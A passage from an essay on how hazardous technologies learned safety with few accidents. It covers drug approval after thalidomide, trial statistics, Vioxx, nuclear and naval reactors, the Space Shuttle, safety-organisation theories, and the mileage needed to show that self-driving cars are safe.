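Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating high drug prices, extravagant advertising and the poor evidence that many drugs worked. His reform bill was losing momentum in July 1962, when he alerted the press to thalidomide. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments that October. Their main new requirement was that a company provide substantial evidence, from "adequate and well-controlled studies", that its drug did what the label claimed. This requirement came from Kefauver's hearings rather than from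 the thalidomide disaster.

The FDA could already refuse an unsafe drug, as Global Health NOW points out, and Kelsey had just done so. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. Other parts of the law applied more directly to the case. The FDA now had to approve each drug before sale, so a drug could no longer go on sale because a busy reviewer missed a deadline. Companies had to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, get the subjects' consent and record who received the drug. They also had to report harmful reactions that appeared after approval.

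Requiring proof of effectiveness also makes drugs safer, because companies supply it by running trials with a comparison group, which show how often the same symptoms occur without the drug. A doctor who sees a headache in one patient cannot tell whether a pill caused it, but if 200 of 1,000 people on the drug get headaches and 100 of 1,000 on a dummy pill do, that is good evidence that the drug causes headaches.

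### How trials ration harm

Companies now test a drug on animals, then on people in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 may involve several hundred patients, and phase 3 up to several thousand. A drug moves to the next, larger phase only if the last one went well enough. AI developers have copied this approach by releasing some models in stages.

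Suppose a new drug seriously harms one person in ten. In a first trial of 50 people, it would harm about five, and the developers would stop. If they had begun with a trial of 3,000 people, it would have harmed about 300. If they had sold it to a million people without a trial, it would have harmed about 100,000.

Even a small trial can expose too many people at once. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412 within little more than an hour. All six developed organ failure but survived. European regulators then advised companies to dose one person first and wait before dosing the next.

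Trials find common harms much more reliably than rare ones. If none of the 50 people in an early trial suffers serious harm, the 3/n rule gives an estimated upper limit of 6 percent on the rate of such harm. If none of 3,000 people does, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The next table shows how likely a trial of 3,000 people is to miss rarer side effects, and how many people they would harm if a million then took the drug.

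| True rate of the side effect | Chance that a trial of 3,000 sees no case | Cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 percent | 1,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37 percent | 333 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74 percent | 100 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 94 percent | 20 |

Real trials are less sensitive than this. If half of the 3,000 people receive a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug, and finding no cases of a side effect among them suggests only that its rate is below 1 in 500. Doctors may also see a single case and attribute it to something else.

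If a harm can occur only in some patients, n is the number of those patients in the trial. About 1 percent of Merrell's research patients were pregnant, so a trial of 3,000 people with the same share would include 31 pregnant women. If the 17 deformed infants among 207 pregnancies reflect the true rate, the chance of seeing no case in 31 pregnancies is only about 7 percent. Merrell's research therefore included more than enough pregnancies to reveal the harm, but nobody was systematically following them.

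Excluding people from trials to protect them can also shift the risk to patients who take the drug later. From 1977 to 1993, the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early trials. The policy protected unborn children from untested drugs, but it also meant that researchers learned less about how new drugs affected women before doctors began prescribing them.

### Harms that appear after approval

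Serious problems still often emerge after a drug goes on sale. In a 2017 *JAMA* paper, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32 percent, the FDA later issued a safety communication or its most serious type of label warning, or the manufacturer withdrew the drug for safety reasons. Half of these drugs had been on sale for more than about four years before the first such event. Only three drugs left the market, so most of the problems called for more careful use rather than a ban. The 32 percent figure also depends on how hard people look for problems.

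Some of the most damaging side effects are not rare. Merck's painkiller Vioxx passed every test the law required and went on sale in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. In a trial of about 2,600 people, 46 of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the dummy pill. The 3/n rule does not help with such a drug, because people also have heart attacks without taking it. Doctors who see a heart attack in an older patient have little reason to suspect a painkiller. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because they extrapolated from trial results, but even the lower figure is several times the number of children that thalidomide harmed.

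Reports from doctors and patients are better at revealing rare, unusual harms. The FDA made reporting easier in 1993 with MedWatch, a voluntary system that supplements the reports companies must send. These reports show that something happened but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported and the system does not record how many people took the drug without trouble.

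In April 2021 American officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six reports of an unusual kind of blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial. If none of them had developed such a clot, that would have supported a rate below about 1 in 7,000. One volunteer did, but investigators had not concluded that the vaccine was to blame. Six cases had also led to the Cutter recall in 1955, when about 400,000 people had received Cutter's vaccine. Officials in 2021 therefore detected a problem that appeared less than a tenth as often. This is some evidence that the procedure had matured, although the unusual combination of clots and low blood platelets also made the cases easier to recognise.

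### The solvent that keeps killing

The solvent in the 1937 elixir is still killing people. *Diethylene glycol* lists poisonings from medicines in Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria between 1990 and 1998. In 2022 more than 300 children, most of them under five, died in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia after taking contaminated syrups, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*. About 70 of the deaths were in The Gambia. On 5 October 2022 the World Health Organization warned against four syrups sold there, according to *Cough syrups* (Chopra, Attia and colleagues, 2023). The labels named an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, as the maker. The Indian government said its own tests had found no contamination.

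In 2025 at least 20 more children died in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh after taking a cough syrup that was nearly half diethylene glycol. Massengill's elixir was 72 percent diethylene glycol, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

These later poisonings had a different cause. Massengill's chemist chose the solvent without checking its effects. Manufacturers now know that it is poisonous and make syrups with glycerol and propylene glycol, which are safe when pure. But a careless or dishonest supplier can sell them a contaminated or substituted batch. A manufacturer that tests every container will find the poison. *Rapid screening of ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol in raw materials* describes cheap field tests for it, which would help countries whose regulators lack money and equipment.

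Chemists identified this cause in 1937, and the remedy is simple. The failure is in enforcement, the last step of the learning loop, which has to work in every factory and every country that imports the product. Perazella (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, blames very uneven regulation around the world. Boilers had the same enforcement problem on a smaller scale, when owners kept running dangerous ones long after engineers knew how to prevent explosions. The lesson lasted where manufacturers were made to apply it, as in the United States, which has not had another diethylene glycol disaster like that of 1937.

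### The cost of delay

Strict testing can also lead to deaths, because patients may die while a useful drug waits for approval. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, an extra year of testing means 1,000 more deaths. The delay is worth it only if it can be expected to prevent more harm than that. A regulator who approves a dangerous drug can expect hearings and bad press, but the people who died waiting for a good one are hard to identify. Their deaths don't look like failures of the approval system, so they rarely lead to improvements in it.

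The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably reducing the share that were ineffective. He calculated that patients lost as much as they would have from a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescription drugs. FDA approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the law to 15.7 a year in the decade after it.

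His critics replied that the law could not explain the whole decline. Approvals had begun to fall before 1962, and drug research also became less productive in Britain, which did not then require proof of effectiveness. But when Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the two countries in 1978, they found a steeper decline in the United States, which suggests regulation was part of the cause.

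Another reply is that many of the older drugs had little value. After 1962 the FDA had experts review drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman inferred the value of new drugs largely from what people bought, but sales are poor evidence that a drug works if doctors and patients cannot tell whether it does. This weakens his estimate of the loss, although it doesn't show that the delays were harmless.

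The polio vaccine shows how much harm both a contaminated medicine and a delay can do. In upstate New York in the summer and autumn of 1955, paralytic polio struck 4.0 of every 100,000 vaccinated children and 20.9 of every 100,000 unvaccinated children. If the vaccine caused the whole difference, it prevented about 169 paralytic cases for every million children who received it. Cutter's mistake caused 158 paralytic cases. A long suspension could therefore have done more harm than the contaminated batches, and the government was right to restart vaccination as soon as it had better tests.

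AIDS made the harm caused by delay much more visible, because patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and campaigned to get them. In 1992 the FDA formalised accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but requires the company to confirm later that patients do better. The same year, Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The agency used the fees to hire more reviewers and promised faster decisions.

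Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken no more than about 56,000. On these figures, the benefit of the extra speed clearly outweighed the harm. But Downing and colleagues found that later safety problems were more common among drugs with accelerated approval and drugs the FDA had approved close to its deadline.

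## Technologies that had to mature with few accidents

The builders of some machines had far fewer accidents to learn from than boilermakers and airlines did, because a single accident could kill the inventor, contaminate a region or end the programme. They learned from substitutes such as small models, tests of separate parts, calculations and near misses. A substitute is useful only if it shows how the real machine would fail, and engineers have often had trouble telling whether it does.

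### The Wright brothers' kites and gliders

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had made about 2,000 glides when he lost control of one in 1896, fell and broke his neck. Wilbur Wright later worked out that these glides had given Lilienthal only about five hours of practice over five years. Wilbur and his brother Orville concluded that control was the main problem and should come before power, because an engine was no help to a pilot who could not steer. A pilot in control of the aircraft could glide down even if its engine stopped.

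In 1899 they flew a kite with a five-foot wingspan and used cords to twist its wings. They then built gliders, which they often flew like kites from the ground at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina. When they rode in the gliders, they stayed low over soft sand. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected from the standard formula:

L = kSV²C

L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet and V the airspeed in miles per hour. C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. The Wrights had used the accepted value of k, 0.005, which dated from the eighteenth century. Their own measurements gave about 0.0033, so the old value made calculated lift about 50% too high.

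In autumn 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel from a six-foot wooden box and a fan, and tested some 200 small wings in it. The glider they designed from the results flew well in 1902, except that it sometimes slid sideways into the sand during a turn. They fixed this by making the rudder movable. They made between 700 and 1,000 glides that season before they built an engine. Their first four powered flights, on 17 December 1903, lasted less than two minutes in total.

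The Wright brothers still worked by trial and error, since no theory of the time could have taught them to control an aircraft without building one. But they had solved most of the control problem before they had a powered aircraft, and few of their trials could have killed them. Samuel Langley, who had more money and a head start, worked on power first. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903.

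The Wright brothers could replace many flights with wind tunnel tests because air flows over a small wing in much the same way as over a large one. They could also use a glider in place of an aeroplane, since it had the same controls. But neither method could reveal faults in parts it didn't include. Gliders have no propeller, for example, so glider flights could not have revealed the propeller fault in the 1908 crash of Orville's aircraft that killed Thomas Selfridge.

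### Predicting nuclear accidents

Engineers deliberately destroyed a small test reactor in Idaho in 1954, but they could hardly do the same with every full-size design. To estimate the chance of a serious accident, they use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks the accident down into smaller failures that happen often enough to count. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years, and two backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts to start. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail when needed about once in 100,000 years.

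The failure rates that probabilistic risk assessments use for individual reactor parts are fairly good. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), note that these rates agree broadly with operating records. Reactors contain thousands of similar valves and pumps, so engineers have plenty of failures to learn from.

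Multiplying the failure rates of separate parts is risky because one event can disable several of them. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes a 1966 estimate by General Electric that its reactors had a one in a million chance of catastrophe each year. The company reached this figure by assuming that three major subsystems would each fail once in 100 years and multiplying the probabilities. The paper applies the same reasoning to the Fukushima nuclear station in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 at once. Separately written computer programs can also fail together.

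Raju counted eight core-damage accidents in the 15,247 reactor-years that commercial reactors had run by the end of 2012. In such an accident, the fuel overheats and begins to melt or break up. Three of the accidents were at Fukushima in Japan, two were at Saint-Laurent in France, and there was one each at Three Mile Island in the United States, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Greifswald in East Germany.

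| Prediction or record | Reactor-years per core-damage accident |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' predictions for three newer designs | 1.4 million to 10 million |
| US Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 20,000 |
| Recent estimates for individual US plants | 10,000 to 250,000 |
| World record to 2012, eight accidents | 1,900 |
| World record to 2012, counting Fukushima as one accident | 2,500 |
| US record, one accident | 3,840 |

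Raju concluded that the manufacturers' predictions were almost certainly wrong, even if safety had improved exponentially. However, two of the three designs had not produced any power by 2012, so the accidents all happened to other, mostly much older reactors. No one can check the predictions directly. Under the 3/n rule, confirming a rate of one accident in 2 million reactor-years would take 6 million reactor-years without an accident, or 15,000 years with 400 reactors running.

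The 1975 study is a fairer test because it described reactors then entering service. At its predicted rate, the expected number of accidents in the US record was 0.19, and the chance of at least one was about 17 percent. The single accident at Three Mile Island is therefore weak evidence against the study. At the same rate, the expected number worldwide was 0.76, and eight occurred. But the study covered American designs, and its figures left out earthquakes, fires and other hazards that can disable several systems at once.

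Siu and colleagues object to worldwide averages of this kind because such averages treat all reactors as identical and ignore improvements. Estimates for American plants alone differ more than tenfold. Siu and colleagues agree, however, that a large gap between the averages and the predictions should make analysts look again at their methods. They also cite Kaiser (2012), who estimated the worldwide rate of severe accidents as of 1979, 1986 and 2011 and found similar rates each time. In the power-law model this would mean an exponent near 1, or no improvement, although three accidents are far too few to establish that.

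Analysts have also had to learn from events. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of many safety systems. The Reactor Safety Study gave the fire only cursory treatment, but later studies modelled fires in detail. According to a later NRC study, leaks from the seals of the main coolant pumps were another type of failure that analysts had not properly recognised in 1975. The study adds that experience had also revealed new ways to rescue a reactor during an accident.

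### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 began with a minor fault. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

In September 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and someone closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, recognized the danger and urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. Airlines had set up confidential reporting in 1976, after a similar failure to pass on a warning.

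The Three Mile Island accident did little harm because a thick concrete building surrounded the reactor. Siu and colleagues put the radioactive iodine that escaped at 0.55 terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. Fukushima released about 130,000 terabecquerels, and Chernobyl, which had no such building, released about 1.2 million. Engineers could therefore study a melted core after a release about one two-millionth the size of Chernobyl's. The American nuclear industry set up an institute to share operating experience and inspect its members' plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better training and control rooms.

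### US naval reactors

The US Navy's reactors are the usual example of a dangerous technology that matured without a serious accident. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, led the programme for more than 33 years. At the end of 2024 it operated 97 reactors and had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). According to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years*, this experience covers 33 reactor core designs. No core-damage accident on a US Navy ship is publicly known.

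Rickover's engineers built full-size prototypes of submarine power plants on land. The first began running in Idaho in 1953, nearly two years before the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea, and in one test it ran for as long as an Atlantic crossing would take. Operators still have to qualify on a working reactor before they join a ship. The reactors are fairly small and simple, and they remain stable after a disturbance even if the crew doesn't act immediately. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the submarine *Seawolf*, but went back to pressurised water and used it in every later class, so experience could carry over from one design to the next.

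In the Navy's nuclear programme, a small headquarters staff makes all the major technical decisions, from design to training. It can therefore apply a fix to the whole fleet, whereas a boiler inspector had to persuade dozens of owners. The Navy can also measure how well its controls work without waiting for an accident, because small radiation doses occur every day and carelessness at a shipyard shows up in the dose figures long before anyone is seriously hurt. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, report that the total dose to the programme's workers and sailors in 2025 was about 2 percent of the 1966 total, although the fleet had 17 percent more nuclear ships. The programme set itself an annual limit of 5 rem per person in 1967, 27 years before that became the federal limit.

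The US Navy has accumulated 7,600 reactor-years without a core-damage accident. By the 3/n rule, this supports a rate below about one accident in 2,500 reactor-years. The chance of such a clean record would be about 2 percent if naval reactors were as dangerous as civil reactors worldwide, and about 14 percent if they were as dangerous as American civil reactors. The Navy's reactors are therefore probably safer than the world average, but the count alone cannot show that they are safer than American civil reactors. Most published accounts of the record also come from the naval reactor programme and its parent agency, the NNSA, whose administrator called the record "near flawless".

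A stronger argument comes from the Soviet navy, which used similar reactors and had several fatal accidents with them. In 1961 the reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant at sea, and eight of the men who improvised a repair died of radiation within weeks. In 1985 a botched refuelling of K-431 caused an explosion that killed ten people. Both navies were working with the same physics, so the difference in their safety records must come mainly from design, workmanship, training and discipline.

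The US Navy submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive in 1963 with 129 people on board. Investigators thought that a seawater pipe had probably burst and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the crew without the power to surface. The shutdown was meant to protect the reactor but may have helped sink the ship, although the loss does not count as a reactor accident by the usual definition. The Navy introduced a quicker way to restart its reactors and a certification programme, SUBSAFE, for the parts that keep water out. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since.

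### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost two of its 135 Space Shuttle flights, and seven astronauts died in each. On 28 January 1986 hot gas leaked through a joint in one of *Challenger*'s solid-fuel booster rockets and destroyed the vehicle 73 seconds after launch. On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch.

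In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. A NASA director told the Los Angeles Times, for *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, that the official estimate before *Challenger* had been 1 in 10,000. Just after the accident, an outside study for NASA put the chance at 1 in 78.

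NASA later recalculated the risk of its shuttle flights using 30 years of flight experience. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives the results, citing the newspaper Florida Today.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, before *Challenger* | about 1 in 100 |
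| Outside study, just after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 |
| NASA in 2011, for flights 1 to 9 | 1 in 9 |
| NASA in 2011, for flights 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 |
| NASA in 2011, for the last flights | 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses over all 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

The chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights was less than one in a million at the managers' estimated failure rate and about 39 percent at the engineers'. NASA's later figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, but only one occurred. Either the early flights were rather lucky or the later figures overstate the risk somewhat.

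Feynman traced the gap partly to the evidence each group used. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps a little better than 1 in 100 with special care. The managers replied that these were mostly unmanned rockets and that a vehicle with people aboard must be far more reliable. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything".

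NASA had plenty of warnings about the booster joints. The rubber O-rings that sealed them had come back from earlier flights partly eroded, which the design did not allow for. Officials noticed these near misses but treated them as evidence of safety. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor left, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

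NASA also changed what counted as a failure in the turbine blades of the main engines. Under aviation rules, a cracked blade was a failure. NASA came to count only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. It set the time limit for using the blades at the point where inspectors had found cracks. The original rule would have set the limit at half that time.

The tests of the main engines did produce ordinary reliability growth. In about 250,000 seconds of running, there were 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half. The power-law exponent is

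b = ln(16/13) / ln 2 = 0.30

This improvement was fast, and most of the running was on test stands, where a failure could destroy equipment without killing a crew. Feynman thought it could have cost much less. Aircraft engine makers usually test materials first, then parts, then the whole engine, but NASA assembled the complete engine early and found its faults by running it. When a blade cracked, engineers had to work out whether the cause was the metal, the heat, the vibration or something else, and a fix could mean redesigning the engine.

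By contrast, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk of flying the Shuttle as a whole fell in steps, by almost tenfold over the whole programme. It hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The big reductions came after the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. Successful flights did little to reduce the risk, and it sometimes rose when managers gave up safety margin for performance.

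Feynman held up the Shuttle's flight software as a good example. Programmers checked each new line, then each module, then the whole system. A separate group then looked for errors as a suspicious customer would. The programmers took any error found at that stage seriously, even though it had harmed nobody, and studied how it had got through. The group had found only about six such errors. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme.

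New rockets still fail more often than predicted. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have removed many of its faults. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, reviewed more than 50 failures in rockets, spacecraft and other major systems and found that human mistakes caused many more of them than faulty parts did. Predictions calculated from the failure rates of parts can easily omit these mistakes.

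### Can organisations learn without a disaster?

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how the United States had regulated several dangerous technologies and asked why the worst predictions had not come true. They found that regulators often used a cautious form of trial and error. The regulators first assumed that the danger might be severe and limited the damage any one mistake could do. They then deliberately tested for the danger and tightened or relaxed precautions as results came in.

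Genetic engineering matured with few accidents. In 1974 biologists agreed to postpone some experiments that moved genes between species. Federal guidelines in 1976 required researchers to do the riskier work in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside. Researchers then put the genes of a mouse virus into gut bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The government began to relax its rules in 1978.

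Morone and Woodhouse thought nuclear regulators had moved away from this approach. Early reactors were small, and regulators relied on distance and strong buildings to limit the harm if one melted. As reactors grew in the 1960s, nobody could be sure the building would hold a molten core, so regulators concentrated on preventing a meltdown. That strategy leaves less room for error and is much harder to test.

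In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini looked at organisations that must avoid major errors rather than learn from them. They and their colleagues had spent long periods with air traffic controllers, an electricity company and the crews of US aircraft carriers. These organisations trained constantly, had several people watch the same critical task, and in busy periods let whoever knew most take charge, whatever their rank. They also encouraged people to report their own mistakes. Researchers of this school often repeat the story of a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes ashore until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a formal commendation.

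But carrier crews had many accidents before they reached this standard. In 1954 alone the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 people in flying accidents. La Porte and Consolini described how organisations keep a low failure rate, which is easier to observe than how they first achieve it. The carriers they visited used procedures that earlier crews had developed over decades of crashes.

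In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz considered how organisations can learn from very few events. An organisation that has had only one accident can examine it in more detail and from more points of view. It can also study near misses or work through imaginary accidents. They recognised that people could easily draw the wrong lesson from these methods. A near collision between two aircraft is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. People can choose whichever interpretation suits them, as NASA's officials did with the O-rings.

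Charles Perrow began writing *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the Three Mile Island accident. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

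Scott Sagan tested the two schools on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the military's record to support the optimists, but he found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin had faulty wiring, so it rang the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

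Sagan found that commanders often took such incidents as proof that the safeguards worked, and that people who feared blame hid other incidents. Safeguards also created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the station with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had exploded, the explosion might have been mistaken for an attack on the station.

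The optimists can answer that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Neither side's main evidence settles the question. Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so it is compatible with one core-damage accident in 2,000 reactor-years or one in 2 million. A clean record may be too short to distinguish a safe organisation from a lucky one, as the naval reactors show. Sagan's evidence is more useful because it shows how people responded to near misses, and an organisation that hides or misreads these loses its main substitute for accidents as a source of lessons.

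### Conditions for a small failure budget

The successful programmes limited the harm a failure could do while their engineers and scientists were still learning. The Wright brothers flew over sand, which softened crashes, and biologists did early genetic engineering experiments in weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The Shuttle, by contrast, carried astronauts on its first launch. Its first four crews had ejection seats, but NASA then disabled and removed them, so later crews could not escape if something failed during launch. Limiting the damage also preserves evidence of what went wrong. Engineers could open the reactor at Three Mile Island and see how far the fuel had melted.

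Technologies that matured with few accidents were tested in conditions that resembled real use. *Challenger*, by contrast, took off on a much colder morning than any previous Shuttle. Rubber seals work less well in the cold, so 24 successful flights in warmer weather were poor evidence about the twenty-fifth. According to Williams and colleagues, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999 because someone had entered a zero in the flight software where there should have been a one. The engineers had tested the software with default values instead of the values used in flight.

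They also understood the physics well enough to know when a small test would predict full-scale results. The Wrights could trust their wind tunnel once they had checked its measurements against a glider. Air flows over a wing the same way in a test as in ordinary flight, and uranium fuel gives off heat in a prototype on land just as it does at sea. NASA's formula for O-ring erosion, by contrast, came from fitting a curve to scattered data, and some measured values were twice what the curve predicted. Without an explanation for the scatter, nobody could rule out much deeper erosion on the next flight.

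Finally, they had time to finish each stage before they depended on the next. Rickover's programme ran its prototype first and still put a submarine to sea in less than seven years. But by the late 1960s, American utilities were ordering civil reactors several times larger than any they had operated, so experience with the smaller ones came too late to change the designs. Feynman found that NASA's engineers could not work fast enough to meet both the launch schedule and the original safety rules, and that the agency relaxed the rules. He thought NASA should propose only schedules it could realistically meet, even if the government then refused to pay for the Shuttle.

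## Self-driving cars: a learned system tested on public roads

Software controls a driverless car's steering, brakes and accelerator, and much of it is learned. Neural networks trained on recorded driving pick out people and vehicles in the data from cameras, radar and lasers, and predict where they will go next. Engineers cannot list every situation the car will meet, so they find many of its faults by driving it. The data from this driving are much better than those for steamboats, because the cars log their own mileage and crashes.

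### The testing problem

Human drivers are the usual standard of comparison. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they met it. By the 3/n rule, they would have to cover about 3/F miles without a death, where F is the human fatality rate per mile. Kalra and Paddock used the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. The rate for 2025 was an estimated 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator.) That gives

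3 / 0.000000011 = 273 million miles

Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an estimated rate of only 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for that period. Self-driving cars would need to drive 294 million miles to show that they match it.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. In 2015 Google had 55 test cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. The calculation assumes that nobody dies and that the software never changes.

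The distances become much longer when the calculation allows for deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars had a fatality rate similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by driving them before release, and recommended simulation, pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

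Cars that are much safer than human drivers need less testing. If their death rate were a fifth of the human rate, about 570 million miles would give the same 80 percent chance of proving them safer, and they could still pass with two deaths during the test. Comparing injuries takes fewer miles than comparing deaths because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the cars would need at least 3.9 million miles without an injury to show a lower rate.

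### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has by far the longest record. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 220.6 million by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo. Most of the evidence that road testing before release could not supply has therefore come from rides with paying passengers.

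The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94 percent | 82 to 99 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82 percent | 77 to 86 |
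| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method, a standard way to put margins of error on counts. They include chance variation in the counts, but not uncertainty in the human figures or error from a poor choice of benchmark.

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73 percent.

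Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a useful comparison. At the 2025 national rate, 220.6 million miles of driving would result in an average of 2.4 deaths, with a 9 percent chance of none. So even zero deaths over that distance could not have shown at 95 percent confidence that the cars had a lower death rate.

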